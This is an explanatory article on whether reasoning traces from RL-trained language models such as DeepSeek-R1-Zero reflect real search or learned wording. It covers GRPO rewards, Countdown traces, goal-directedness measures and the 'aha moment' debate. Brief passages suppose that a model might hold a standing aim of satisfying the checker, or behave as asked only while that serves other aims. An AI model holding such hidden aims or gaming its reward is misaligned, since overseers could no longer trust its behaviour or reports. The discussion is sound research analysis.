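# Search-like reasoning in language models trained by reinforcement learning: planning or verbal habit

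## How language models are trained to reason with checkable answers

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the type widely known. Developers build such models by adding a training stage on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and code. The working often resembles a person's, with false starts, corrections, repeated calculations and stated plans. Researchers disagree about whether these passages are a search for the answer or a way of writing that the model learned from text and that the added training made more frequent. Much of the disagreement is about what the training rewards and what it ignores.

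### From next-token prediction to written reasoning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, numerals, and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. Because the draw is random, a model given the same problem a dozen times will usually produce a dozen different outputs. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so training makes an output more likely by raising those probabilities.

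Pretraining, the largest stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters to give more probability to each token that came next in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gave one of Meta's large base models the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

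DeepSeek's base model could have learned verbal habits like writing "wait" and "let me check" before any reinforcement learning. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025), the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. This data included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore a lot of written reasoning. Some of the pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

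The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. Models produced such traces before anyone trained them specifically to do so; adding "Let's think step by step" to a question was often enough. A trace can help because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for its next prediction. For example, once a model has written 40 × 14 = 560, it can use 560 in later steps without computing the product again. A reader can't tell just by looking at a particular step whether it helped in this way.

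Developers have two main ways of changing how a base model writes. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it example texts, typically questions with good answers, and raise the probability of each successive token in them. This is the same operation as pretraining, applied to a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. When another model wrote the examples, the procedure is called distillation. The method has a weakness for teaching reasoning, because the model learns to write what the examples contain. In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek's researchers argue that answers written by people often leave out the reflection and checking a learner would need to see.

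### Rewarding the answer

The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own outputs rather than from text it is given to copy. Each output is scored, and the update raises the probability of those that scored well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program does the scoring. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper on an openly documented family of models, named the method. It replaced the learned model of human preferences, which was already an established way to score outputs, with a verification function. For a mathematics problem, the function compares the final answer, which the model must write in a set place such as a box, with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the code on test cases.

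*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to correct format, which required the reasoning to appear between an opening and a closing tag. The researchers left out a learned grader of the reasoning because, in their experience, large-scale training had produced outputs that scored well with such a grader without being good. A trace could therefore contain a false equation, a pointless detour or a page of repetition and still earn the full reward, as long as the answer was right and the tags were in place.

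Reinforcement learning doesn't require this choice. DeepSeek's earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a variant in which a trained grader scores every step. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese, so its successor, R1, also received a small reward for the share of words in its trace that were in the target language. On general requests, a safety grader assessed R1's reasoning together with its answers. Lambert lists format and language rewards as common practice among developers. These rewards can shape how a trace looks, but none of them measures whether a step is correct.

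### One step of GRPO

Most RLVR systems use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*.

Take a problem *q*. The current model writes a group of *G* outputs for it, *o*₁ to *o*_G. DeepSeek used 16 per question for R1-Zero and 64 in the original work. The checker reads the final answer of each output and returns a reward *r*ᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one if we leave the format reward aside. The algorithm then computes for each output an advantage:

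*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update changes the model's parameters to make outputs that did better than their group (positive advantage) more probable and those that did worse (negative advantage) less probable, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping term limits how much any single step can gain by changing a probability, and a penalty helps keep the model close to a reference copy of itself.

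If 4 of 16 outputs are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87 and each wrong output gets about −0.26, so a correct output is reinforced much more strongly when it is rare. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Lambert reports that many developers therefore restrict training to problems that the starting model already solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

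In the ordinary version, every token of an output gets the same advantage. If the answer is correct, training reinforces three paragraphs of confusion along with the line that solved the problem. If a slip in the last line makes the answer wrong, training also makes the sound algebra before it less likely. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, objected in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that dead ends inside a successful output are rewarded too. The objection is fair, but over many thousands of groups, a kind of step that appears more often in correct outputs than in wrong ones will become more likely on balance, and one that tends to ruin answers will become less likely. This averaging still cannot distinguish steps that produce correct answers from steps that merely accompany them.

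The reward acts only on outputs the model has written, so it cannot reinforce a behavior that never appears in the samples. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviors already present in successful outputs.

### The behaviors in question

Gandhi and colleagues identified four behaviors that depart from linear reasoning: backtracking, verification, subgoal setting and backward chaining. One can add the length of the deliberation, which grew steadily while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. The examples in the table all use one puzzle from Gandhi and colleagues' paper, reaching 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4. One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

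| Behavior | What it consists in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | Abandoning a line of attack and returning to an earlier point | "30 + 25 is already 55, too high. Back to the start: 30 − 25." |
| Self-verification | Checking a result already produced | "Check: 30 − 25 is 5, plus 3 is 8, times 4 is 32." |
| Subgoal setting | Announcing an intermediate result to reach on the way | "First I need an 8, then I can multiply by 4." |
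| Backward chaining | Working from the target back to the given numbers | "32 divided by 4 is 8, so the other three numbers must make 8." |
| Extended deliberation | Continuing to explore or re-examine at length before answering | "That works, but let me try another route to be sure." |

The categories overlap. Working backward from 32 to 8 also sets a subgoal, and backtracking usually follows a failed check. They are also categories of text. Gandhi and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to identify the patterns in the outputs, such as wording that compares a result with the condition it should meet. The resulting counts measure how often a model writes such a comparison, not whether the comparison influenced what the model wrote next.

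### A trace from Countdown

The puzzle in the table comes from Countdown, a game researchers favor for this kind of study. The player gets three or four numbers and must combine them to reach a target, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and each number at most once. The game requires almost no mathematical knowledge, and a program can check any answer immediately. The set of possible expressions is also small enough to count. Using all three numbers, there are 192 possible expressions (six orders, sixteen choices of two operations, two placements of the brackets), though many have the same value. Using all four numbers, there are 7,680.

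Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on this game alone. They followed the R1-Zero recipe, with one reward for the right answer and one for the format. They used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, which compares an output with the forecast of a second trained network instead of the group average that GRPO uses. By the end of training, the model wrote every trace in the same rigid form, with each attempt followed by its value and a verdict in brackets. The paper prints one trace in full, for the task of making 28 from 20, 14 and 40. After a sentence or two restating the problem, the trace contains five attempts.

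| Attempt | Value in the trace | Correct value | Verdict in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | 6 | not 28 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | 46 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | 34 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | 74 | not 28 |
| 40 × 14 / 20 | 28 | 28 | this works |

The model then gives (40 × 14) / 20 as its answer, which is correct.

The first line of the trace gives 40 − 14 as 10 and arrives at −10, but 40 − 14 is 26 and the whole expression comes to 6. The next line does the same subtraction correctly. Rejecting the first attempt was still right, since 6 is not 28 either. If this output had come up during training, the error would not have affected the reward. When only the answer is rewarded, bad arithmetic in a rejected attempt matters only if it leads the model to discard a combination that would have worked. An error that yields a false 28 is different, because the model would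 probably submit it and lose the reward. Training therefore puts much more pressure on some parts of the written arithmetic than on others.

The first four attempts keep the numbers in the same order and run through every combination of plus and minus, after which the trace turns to multiplication and division. Every line is at least worded as a check, and the trace returns to the starting numbers after each failure. It sets no subgoals and does not chain backward from the target. Someone working backward might have noticed that 28 is twice 14 and that 40 / 20 is 2, which is an easier solution than the trace's route through 560. Plain enumeration is good enough for three numbers but not for four, because Lee and colleagues capped outputs at 1,024 tokens, far too few to list thousands of expressions. Success with four numbers therefore depends on which attempts come early.

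One can read such a trace as a search. The model proposes a candidate, compares its value with the target, continues if they differ and stops if they match, and it stops at the right place. *DeepSeek-R1* takes this kind of view of DeepSeek's own, much larger model, saying that it learned improved reasoning strategies although nobody taught it how to reason. One can also read the trace as learned wording. The attempts come in a stock order, and a failure doesn't affect the next attempt, even though 74 is much too high and 34 only a little. Most early attempts fail, so "not 28" is a safe thing to write after one. Kambhampati leans towards this kind of suspicion. He told Science News that to train on outcomes alone and conclude that the model has learned something about the process is to "delude yourself". Even the botched first line fits both readings, because the model may have compared −10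 with 28 and found them different, or it may have written the verdict that usually comes there.

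## What would separate goal-directed search from a verbal habit

A single trace with one target cannot show whether a model is searching or repeating learned wording, because either could produce the same text. The two explanations predict different text for cases where the target is another number, a check comes out differently, or a line is missing. Deriving those predictions requires a definition of search that some text could fail to meet.

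### Search in a problem space

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, developed the classical definition of search partly by studying what people said while thinking aloud over puzzles. In their account, a problem has a space of states, a set of moves that turn one state into another, and a test for goal states. Solving the problem means generating states until one passes the test. Most spaces are too large to generate in full, so a solver also needs a rule for choosing which state to make moves from next.

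In the Countdown puzzle with 20, 14 and 40, the starting state is the three numbers, and a move replaces two of them with their sum, difference, product or quotient. There are 18 possible first moves, because there are three pairs and each has six results, since subtraction and division can run either way. Multiplying 40 by 14 gives the state (560, 20), and dividing 560 by 20 gives the target, 28. The rule for choosing moves can be a fixed order, or it can use the gap between the current state and the goal, for instance by preferring subtraction or division when a value is much too high. A solver with a very good rule hardly needs to search, so a long list of attempts is not evidence of skill.

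Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, carry this definition over to language models. Given an input *x*, a search produces a chain of states

*s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), …, *s*ₖ = *f*ₖ(*s*ₖ₋₁)

and halts at the first *k* for which *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) = 1, where *H* is the goal test. The solver picks each move *f* in the light of the state before it. Having many steps does not make a process a search on this definition. Both the next step and the stopping time have to depend on the intermediate states, so a routine that always runs for exactly five steps fails, however sensible each step looks.

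The same researchers explain that a model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, which is too little for a problem that needs an open-ended number of steps. Writing down partial results removes that limit, so a trace can contain a search, though this doesn't show that any given trace does. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish search from memorization, which reproduces text almost exactly, and from the completion of familiar patterns. They suggest that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason its way through a fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by something like muscle memory. Lee and colleagues' model is in the second position, since it practiced only Countdown during its reinforcement learning.

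*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) treats models such as o1 and R1 as one application of the principles behind think-aloud records. Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared 170,000 traces from 17 models with 54 from people. They marked 28 elements from cognitive science, including goal management, verification and backtracking. People nested goals and monitored their own progress more, whereas the models mostly reasoned forward in a shallow sequence. These labels describe the shape of the text, but like Gandhi and colleagues' counts, they cannot distinguish a working check from a habit of writing one. Kambhampati objects to reading traces as thought at all.

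### Attributing a goal from behavior

Philosophers have an older approach to the question, which ignores how a system works and considers how well a goal predicts its behavior. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, called this the intentional stance. One treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. A person playing a chess computer does this when predicting that it will leave a knight alone because taking it would lose a rook. Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system that one can predict in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

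Suppose the Countdown model wants 28 and believes the values it has written. It should pass over −10, 46, 34 and 74 and submit the expression that gives 28, which is what happened. It should also submit an incorrect expression if it miscalculates the value as 28. By Dennett's standard, the model has the goal of reaching 28 if these predictions keep succeeding, whether practice or something more sophisticated produced the text.

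Dennett's safeguard is that attributing beliefs and goals to a system should help us predict something we couldn't already predict. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put. The same problem applies to much of the Countdown trace. Anyone who had read a dozen of this model's rigid traces could predict the order of the attempts without mentioning a goal. Attributing a goal helps only in predicting where the trace will stop, and only when the target varies.

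MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The method starts from a set of decisions *D* and a utility function *U*, which scores outcomes. It then constructs a family of model agents that pursue *U* with every degree of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. The score is the margin by which the best of these models beats blind guessing at predicting the system's real decisions:

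MEG_*U*(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_*D* ( log π′(*D* | what the agent observes) − log (1/|*D*|) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual behavior, π′ ranges over the model agents, and |*D*| is the number of options at a decision. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best model also goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, and the average natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is −0.50. A coin toss would average −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its movements perfectly.

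To apply this to the Countdown trace, let the decision after each attempt be whether to submit or go on, and let the utility reward a correct submission and fall slightly with each further attempt. Each decision has two options and can add at most 0.69 to the score. A model that behaved on every run as it did in the printed trace would get the maximum score on this puzzle, about 3.5 for the five decisions, but so would a model that always submitted its fifth attempt. Only puzzles with other targets would give the two models different scores. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that when a system takes its goal from an instruction, the utility function must also cover the instruction.

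They also warn against scoring a language model by the text it outputs. Any policy without randomness is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so a model that wrote "wait" after every line, whatever the line contained, would score as perfectly goal-directed toward writing "wait". Easy goals are also uninformative. When the researchers enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the score of the best policy for reaching it fell, because more ways of moving would have done well. Similarly, reaching a Countdown target that dozens of different expressions produce is weak evidence of goal-directed search.

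Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such scores measure an objective property. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good as any strategy for finding it. MEG is then zero, but they point out that zero is also the highest score any behavior could get in that maze. It is also unclear how finely to describe a goal. A mouse may want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. The Countdown model might be trying to make the target, or to make it using all the numbers it has been given. The rules let a player leave numbers out, so if the target is 60 and the model is given 40, 20 and other numbers, 40 + 20 would satisfy the first description but not the second. The objection seems strong against a single, absolute degree of goal-directedness. It has less force when researchers compare two stated hypotheses on puzzles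 where the hypotheses predict different text, and a program can generate any number of such puzzles.

### Six tests

The definition of search, together with the demand that a goal predict something, yields six tests.

| Test | Prediction if the trace is a search | Prediction if it is only a verbal habit | Study that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the goal | The trace stops at the first attempt that reaches the new goal | The trace stops after the usual number or kind of attempts | The same problem with many targets; an altered target under an otherwise fixed trace |
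| Change the result of a check | The next step changes with it | The next step keeps its usual form | Editing a value or verdict and letting the model continue |
| Look for values passed back from deep in the search | A bad outcome several moves ahead lowers the preference for the first move | Preferences follow how the first move looks | Extracting a tree of moves from the trace and asking which values predict the choice |
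| Count returns to refuted candidates | They stay out, unless the model has reason to doubt the refutation | They come back as often as familiar wording tends to | Parsing the attempts and matching equivalent ones |
| Vary the difficulty | Effort grows with the number of candidates the solver has to go through | Effort follows surface features such as the length or topic of the problem | Problems of identical form, with difficulty computed by a program |
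| Remove a step | Losing a step that carried information changes the answer, or the model has to redo the work | The answer stays the same | Deleting, shortening or rewriting steps; measurements inside the model |

A solver that looks ahead should give up an attractive first move when its continuations fail. For example, if the goal is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, adding 30 and 4 looks like an excellent start because 34 is only 2 away, while subtracting 25 from 30 looks poor. But 34, 25 and 3 cannot make 32, whereas 5 can be added to 3 to make 8, and 8 times 4 is 32. Game-playing programs look ahead in this way by passing the values of later positions back up the tree to the first move. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on the board game four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. The three-number trace leaves little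 room for such a test, because each attempt is a complete expression with no later steps to evaluate.

Retries are hard to interpret as evidence of search. The printed trace never repeats a rejected attempt, but a memorized list wouldn't either. Repeats can also be disguised by reordering, as when a model rejects 40 + 14 − 20 and later tries 14 + 40 − 20. Some repeats are also reasonable. The trace miscalculates 40 − 14 − 20, so a careful solver that ran out of options should recheck it.

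Difficulty needs a measure that doesn't depend on trace length. Adding a fourth number makes Countdown harder, but it also makes the problem look different, and a model could have learned to write longer traces for longer lists of numbers. Changing only the target avoids this. For a solver that works through a fixed list of candidate solutions, difficulty depends on how far down the list the first correct one appears, which may have little to do with what a person finds hard.

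Even if a model is searching, deleting a step from its reasoning need not change the answer. If a failed attempt is deleted, the model might simply try it again. A check that passed can usually be deleted too, because it only confirmed a result the model already had. The informative test is to delete a failed check or a value that later steps use. A model that had found 28 internally before writing anything might still write out four failed attempts and a success in perfect order. It would pass the other tests on the page but fail this one.

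### Changing the target from 28 to 46

The second attempt in the printed trace, 40 − 14 + 20, comes to 46. If the puzzle had asked for 46 and the attempts had come in the same order, a model that checks each attempt against the target should have accepted this one and stopped. A model that rejects early attempts out of habit would have written "not 46" and gone on to the third attempt, which comes to 34. Likewise, a model that checks should stop at the third attempt if the target is 34 and at the fourth if it is 74.

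A new target may also change which expressions the model tries, since the model reads the target before writing anything. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the trace up to "= 46", changing only the target wherever it appears, and letting the model continue from there. They can also leave the target at 28 and change the written value from 46 to 28. A model that relies on the written value would then accept a false solution.

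The arithmetic error in the first line allows an unusually clear test. The expression equals 6, but the trace gives −10. If the target were 6, a solver that compares the written value with the goal should reject the expression, even though it solves the puzzle. If the model accepted it, something other than the written value must have determined its decision.

If the trace does stop at 46, that would show that a failed check leads the model to continue and a passed one leads it to stop, which is the minimum for a search. It would not show whether failures affect what the model tries next. The stock order of the printed trace suggests that they have very little effect. The model would then have a working goal test but a poor rule for choosing moves. Such blind enumeration still counts as search in the classical sense, as long as the test works.

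In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a model that acts instead of calculating. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, moved one square at a time through grids of open squares and walls toward a marked square. When the researchers swapped the start and the goal on the same grids, they found no significant difference in how often the model chose the best available move. A habit of drifting toward one corner would have produced a difference. The goal named in the prompt evidently guided the moves, although the result concerns only the moves, not the steps the model wrote along the way.

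### Habits that carry out a search

Search-like reasoning can be both a verbal habit and a goal-directed search, because a model can learn a way of writing that performs a search when it is followed. A*, a standard search algorithm, always expands the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A* Post-Training* (2026) describes how to put such a search into ordinary language by pairing each fact and rule of a logic problem with phrases, so that a string of sentences corresponds to a run of the algorithm. A model that had learned to write these sentences, and wrote the right ones for new problems, would have acquired a pattern of wording from its training text. It would also be searching, because it could not pick the right next sentence without taking account of the states it had reached.

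So we cannot tell what the wording does from its origin. The contrast that Nwadike and colleagues draw between reasoning and muscle memory seems too sharp. A model trained on ten thousand Countdown puzzles might learn which expressions tend to be right for which numbers, and the written checks could then play no part in finding the answer. It might equally learn a routine of proposing an expression, working it out and comparing the result with the target. Both would be products of repetition, but following a fixed routine does not rule out search, since a conventional chess program also follows one.

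The tests can show which parts of a trace depend on the state of the problem and which don't. A single model may well have both. For example, it can make its attempts in a stock order, test each result against the goal, and still write phrases such as "let me double-check" that have no effect. A habit of always stopping after a fixed number of lines is the easiest to rule out, because a model that had it would fail most puzzles whose solutions came elsewhere in its list. It is harder to judge models that get the answer right and write checks that may or may not have helped.

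### A goal within one problem and a standing goal

A model that passed all six tests would be pursuing the target of 28 for as long as the puzzle lasted. Given a target of 46, it would pursue that just as readily, because the prompt supplies the goal and the next prompt replaces it. A standing goal, by contrast, persists from one situation to the next and influences what the system does even where nobody has mentioned it.

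Dennett's discussion of the thermostat illustrates the difference. A simple thermostat has a state we might describe as believing that the room is too cold, but only because someone has connected it to a thermometer and a boiler. Connected to other equipment, the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett then imagines giving it more abilities, so that it can recognize shivering occupants by sight, infer cold from being in Winnipeg in December, buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything but keeping a room warm, and makes it easier to say that its states are about warmth. The Countdown model resembles the simple thermostat in that its goal is whatever the puzzle specifies.

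Training might still have given a model a more lasting aim, such as getting answers past the checker. Puzzle traces could not reveal this aim, because as long as the checker is accurate, aiming to satisfy it and aiming to solve the puzzle lead to the same text. Telling the two aims apart would take situations in which they lead to different behavior. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own measure, which reflects how well a utility function predicts behavior in the situations sampled. They suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, should keep predicting behavior when the situation changes.

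Arghal and colleagues' grid experiments show how hard it is to infer a model's goals from its behavior alone. When a locked door blocked the way, GPT-OSS-20B fetched the key and reached its destination every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves went toward it. In grids with two equally short routes, it collected the key in 67.3 percent of runs. This could be a habit of fetching keys, a weak, lasting attraction to them, or a reasonable response to a prompt that explained what keys are for. Lower success on harder grids is also ambiguous, because it may reflect limited ability rather than a missing goal. The researchers add that a system with other aims could still behave as asked whenever that served those aims. For these reasons, they combined the behavioral tests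 with measurements of the model's internal activations.

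## How the behaviors change during reinforcement learning

Tracking a model's behavior during training is much easier than running some of the tests that could separate search from habit, which involve editing a trace or measuring the model's activations. Developers save copies of the model at intervals (checkpoints), give each copy the same problems, and record how often it is right, how much it writes, and how often it uses phrases like "wait" or "let me check". DeepSeek published such a record for R1-Zero, which started much of the argument about where search-like behavior comes from.

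### DeepSeek-R1-Zero over 10,400 steps

R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3 Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. It trained for 10,400 steps and wrote 16 outputs for each of 32 problems at every step, or about 5.3 million outputs in total. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer but gave no advice on how to reason. DeepSeek's researchers left out such advice so that any strategies that appeared would not come from the instructions.

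*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during training. The January 2025 preprint gave the final figure as 71.0 percent. The reasoning traces grew to thousands of tokens over the same run. Most of the improvement came on hard problems. On MATH, which sorts problems into five difficulty levels, the model soon reached 90 to 95 percent accuracy on the three easiest levels and stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55 to 90 percent.

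The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* also tracks the wording of the traces. Three experts listed ten reflective words, and the count of these words rose fivefold to sevenfold over the run. The model used "wait" in a different pattern, hardly at all early in training, occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and far more after step 8,000. DeepSeek's researchers infer that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

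At least part of the late spike has a simpler explanation. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. According to the Methods section of the *Nature* paper, this made both accuracy and length jump. An output that hits the limit before reaching an answer gets no accuracy reward, so the limit penalizes the longest traces, which are probably the ones in which a model backtracks most often. Yet the paper's main text attributes the growth in length "only" to the model's intrinsic adaptation. That may be accurate for the first 8,000 steps, when the limit stayed the same, but it is hard to reconcile with the jump at step 8,200.

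### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's showcase for emergent reflection is a trace from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides, isolates the remaining root, squares again and arrives at

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

After some lines that the published table leaves out, the model writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again from the original equation.

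The model's quartic was correct. It factors into (x² − x − a)(x² + x + 1 − a), and the only root that satisfies the original equation is x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, so the model needed only to factor it. Instead, the model announces an insight and starts over, repeating its first attempt. It squares once, isolates the root and proposes to square again, and the excerpt ends there without an answer. The omitted lines may contain an error that justified starting over, but the lines DeepSeek printed contain no error or correction.

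Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that DeepSeek's team responded to peer reviewers by toning down the anthropomorphic language and clarifying technical details. In the preprint, reflection and the exploration of alternatives "arise spontaneously", and the aha moment is a "captivating example" of what reinforcement learning can produce. In *Nature*, such behaviors "seemed to emerge organically", and the aha moment is a sudden increase in the use of "wait". The *Nature* version keeps the trace and the remark that the trace let the researchers witness "the power and beauty" of reinforcement learning. Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, still told Science News that people had over-anthropomorphized the model's outputs.

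The new definition is better because anyone with the traces can check a word count. It also supports a weaker claim than the preprint's claim that the model had learned to rethink its approach.

### Counting by keyword and by judge

Researchers count behaviors in traces by searching for keywords or by asking another language model to label the text. Both methods produce errors, some of which could distort a trend.

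DeepSeek's ten words were "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Several are common in mathematical writing that involves no reflection, such as "evaluate the integral", and "but" can turn up anywhere. The list also misses behavior that uses other words. For example, a model playing Countdown can backtrack by writing "Back to the start". All ten words are English, although R1-Zero mixed English with Chinese. When DeepSeek trained a smaller model without a reward for staying in one language, the mixing got worse as training went on, so an English list might miss more reflection late in a run than early.

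Raw counts of reflective words can rise because traces get longer. If a trace becomes six times as long and the proportion of reflective words stays the same, their count also rises sixfold. R1-Zero's traces grew a great deal, so a fivefold to sevenfold rise in the count could have occurred with little or no change in how densely the model used these words. A rate per thousand tokens would show whether the density changed. Longer traces alone would not explain the rise of "wait," which went from nearly absent to frequent.

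A language model used as a judge can recognize reflection in unfamiliar wording, and researchers can measure its errors against human labels. Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested a judge built on DeepSeek-V3 this way. The researchers gave the judge a description of reflection and a few examples, then compared its labels with human labels on 120 questions from each of three benchmarks.

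| Benchmark | Share of flagged outputs that people also called reflective | Share of reflective outputs the judge found |
|---|---|---|
| CruxEval (predicting a program's output) | 98% | 76% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 95% | 71% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 100% | 61% |

For every 100 GSM8K outputs that the judge flags as containing reflection, about 95 do contain it, and the judge misses about 39 others that also do. If the judge missed the same share throughout training, the measured trend would keep its shape. The trend would be misleading if that share changed, for instance because the model moved from blunt admissions of error to subtler ones. Checking for this requires human labels from several checkpoints.

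### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu, Chen and colleagues challenged DeepSeek's account in a 2025 blog post, *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. Within days of R1-Zero's release, several groups had trained small models of 1 to 7 billion parameters in the same way and reported aha moments too. Liu and colleagues tested base models from five families before any such training, drawing eight responses to each of 500 MATH problems at each of several sampling temperatures. Models from every family except Llama 3 already wrote phrases of self-reflection.

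The post also describes "superficial self-reflection," in which a base model writes phrases that suggest it is reconsidering its work, but these do not reliably lead to a correct answer.

This conflicts less with DeepSeek's data than it seems to. The two groups were counting different things, since Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their list of keywords because a model may produce it without reflecting, while DeepSeek calls the sudden rise of that word the aha moment. DeepSeek's own figures also imply that the base model used reflective words, because a fivefold to sevenfold increase requires some to have been there at the start. The blog post does undermine the idea that reinforcement learning created reflection from nothing.

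*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* went further back and tested models partway through pretraining, using 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model family with versions of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. In one setting, called situational reflection, a stronger model inserted small errors into correct solutions so that they led to a wrong answer. The researchers then added the word "Wait," and let the checkpoint continue. Across six sets of problems, the checkpoint recovered the right answer at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set.

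Reflecting at least once is a low bar when the sets contain between 605 and 9,070 problems. The researchers also counted every correct answer as reflection, even when the model never mentioned a mistake and may have solved the problem afresh. The trends are more persuasive, since accuracy rose with pretraining computation and its correlation with the logarithm of that computation averaged 0.76 across the six sets. On GSM8K, nearly all of that relationship came from outputs that explicitly identified an error, for which the correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.01 for correct answers that mentioned no error.

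A further experiment varied the added words. Some checkpoints got the faulty solution with nothing after it, some got "Wait," and some got "Wait, I made a mistake". The full admission raised accuracy a great deal. With "Wait," alone the result fell in between, and the researchers found that it followed a simple formula:

accuracy with "Wait," = *e* × (accuracy with the full admission) + (1 − *e*) × (accuracy without any mention of error when nothing is added)

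Here *e* is the share of outputs in which the model went on to identify an error. With invented figures, if *e* is 0.4 and the two accuracies are 60 and 20 percent, "Wait," alone should give 36 percent. Because the researchers chose which words to add, the gain from the full admission is an effect of wording on answers, in models that had no reinforcement learning. A learned phrase can thus change what comes after it. But the researchers supplied the phrase, and R1-Zero hardly ever wrote "wait" on its own early in training. Reinforcement learning may have made the model more likely to start a kind of continuation it could already complete.

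Correcting their own mistakes was much harder for these checkpoints. When the researchers gave them their own wrong solutions, they recovered at least once in 154 of the 240 combinations. On GSM8K, the rate at which models identified an error correlated at 0.75 with pretraining computation, compared with 0.26 for the rate at which they then got the answer right. The test is severe because it includes only problems that every checkpoint of a given size had failed. Still, in one of the coding tasks the models began pointing out their own errors well before they could fix them, which fits what Liu and colleagues saw in finished base models.

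### Length follows the reward

Liu and colleagues also deny that longer traces are a sign of growing reflection. They attribute the added length to reinforcement learning optimizing a well-designed reward.

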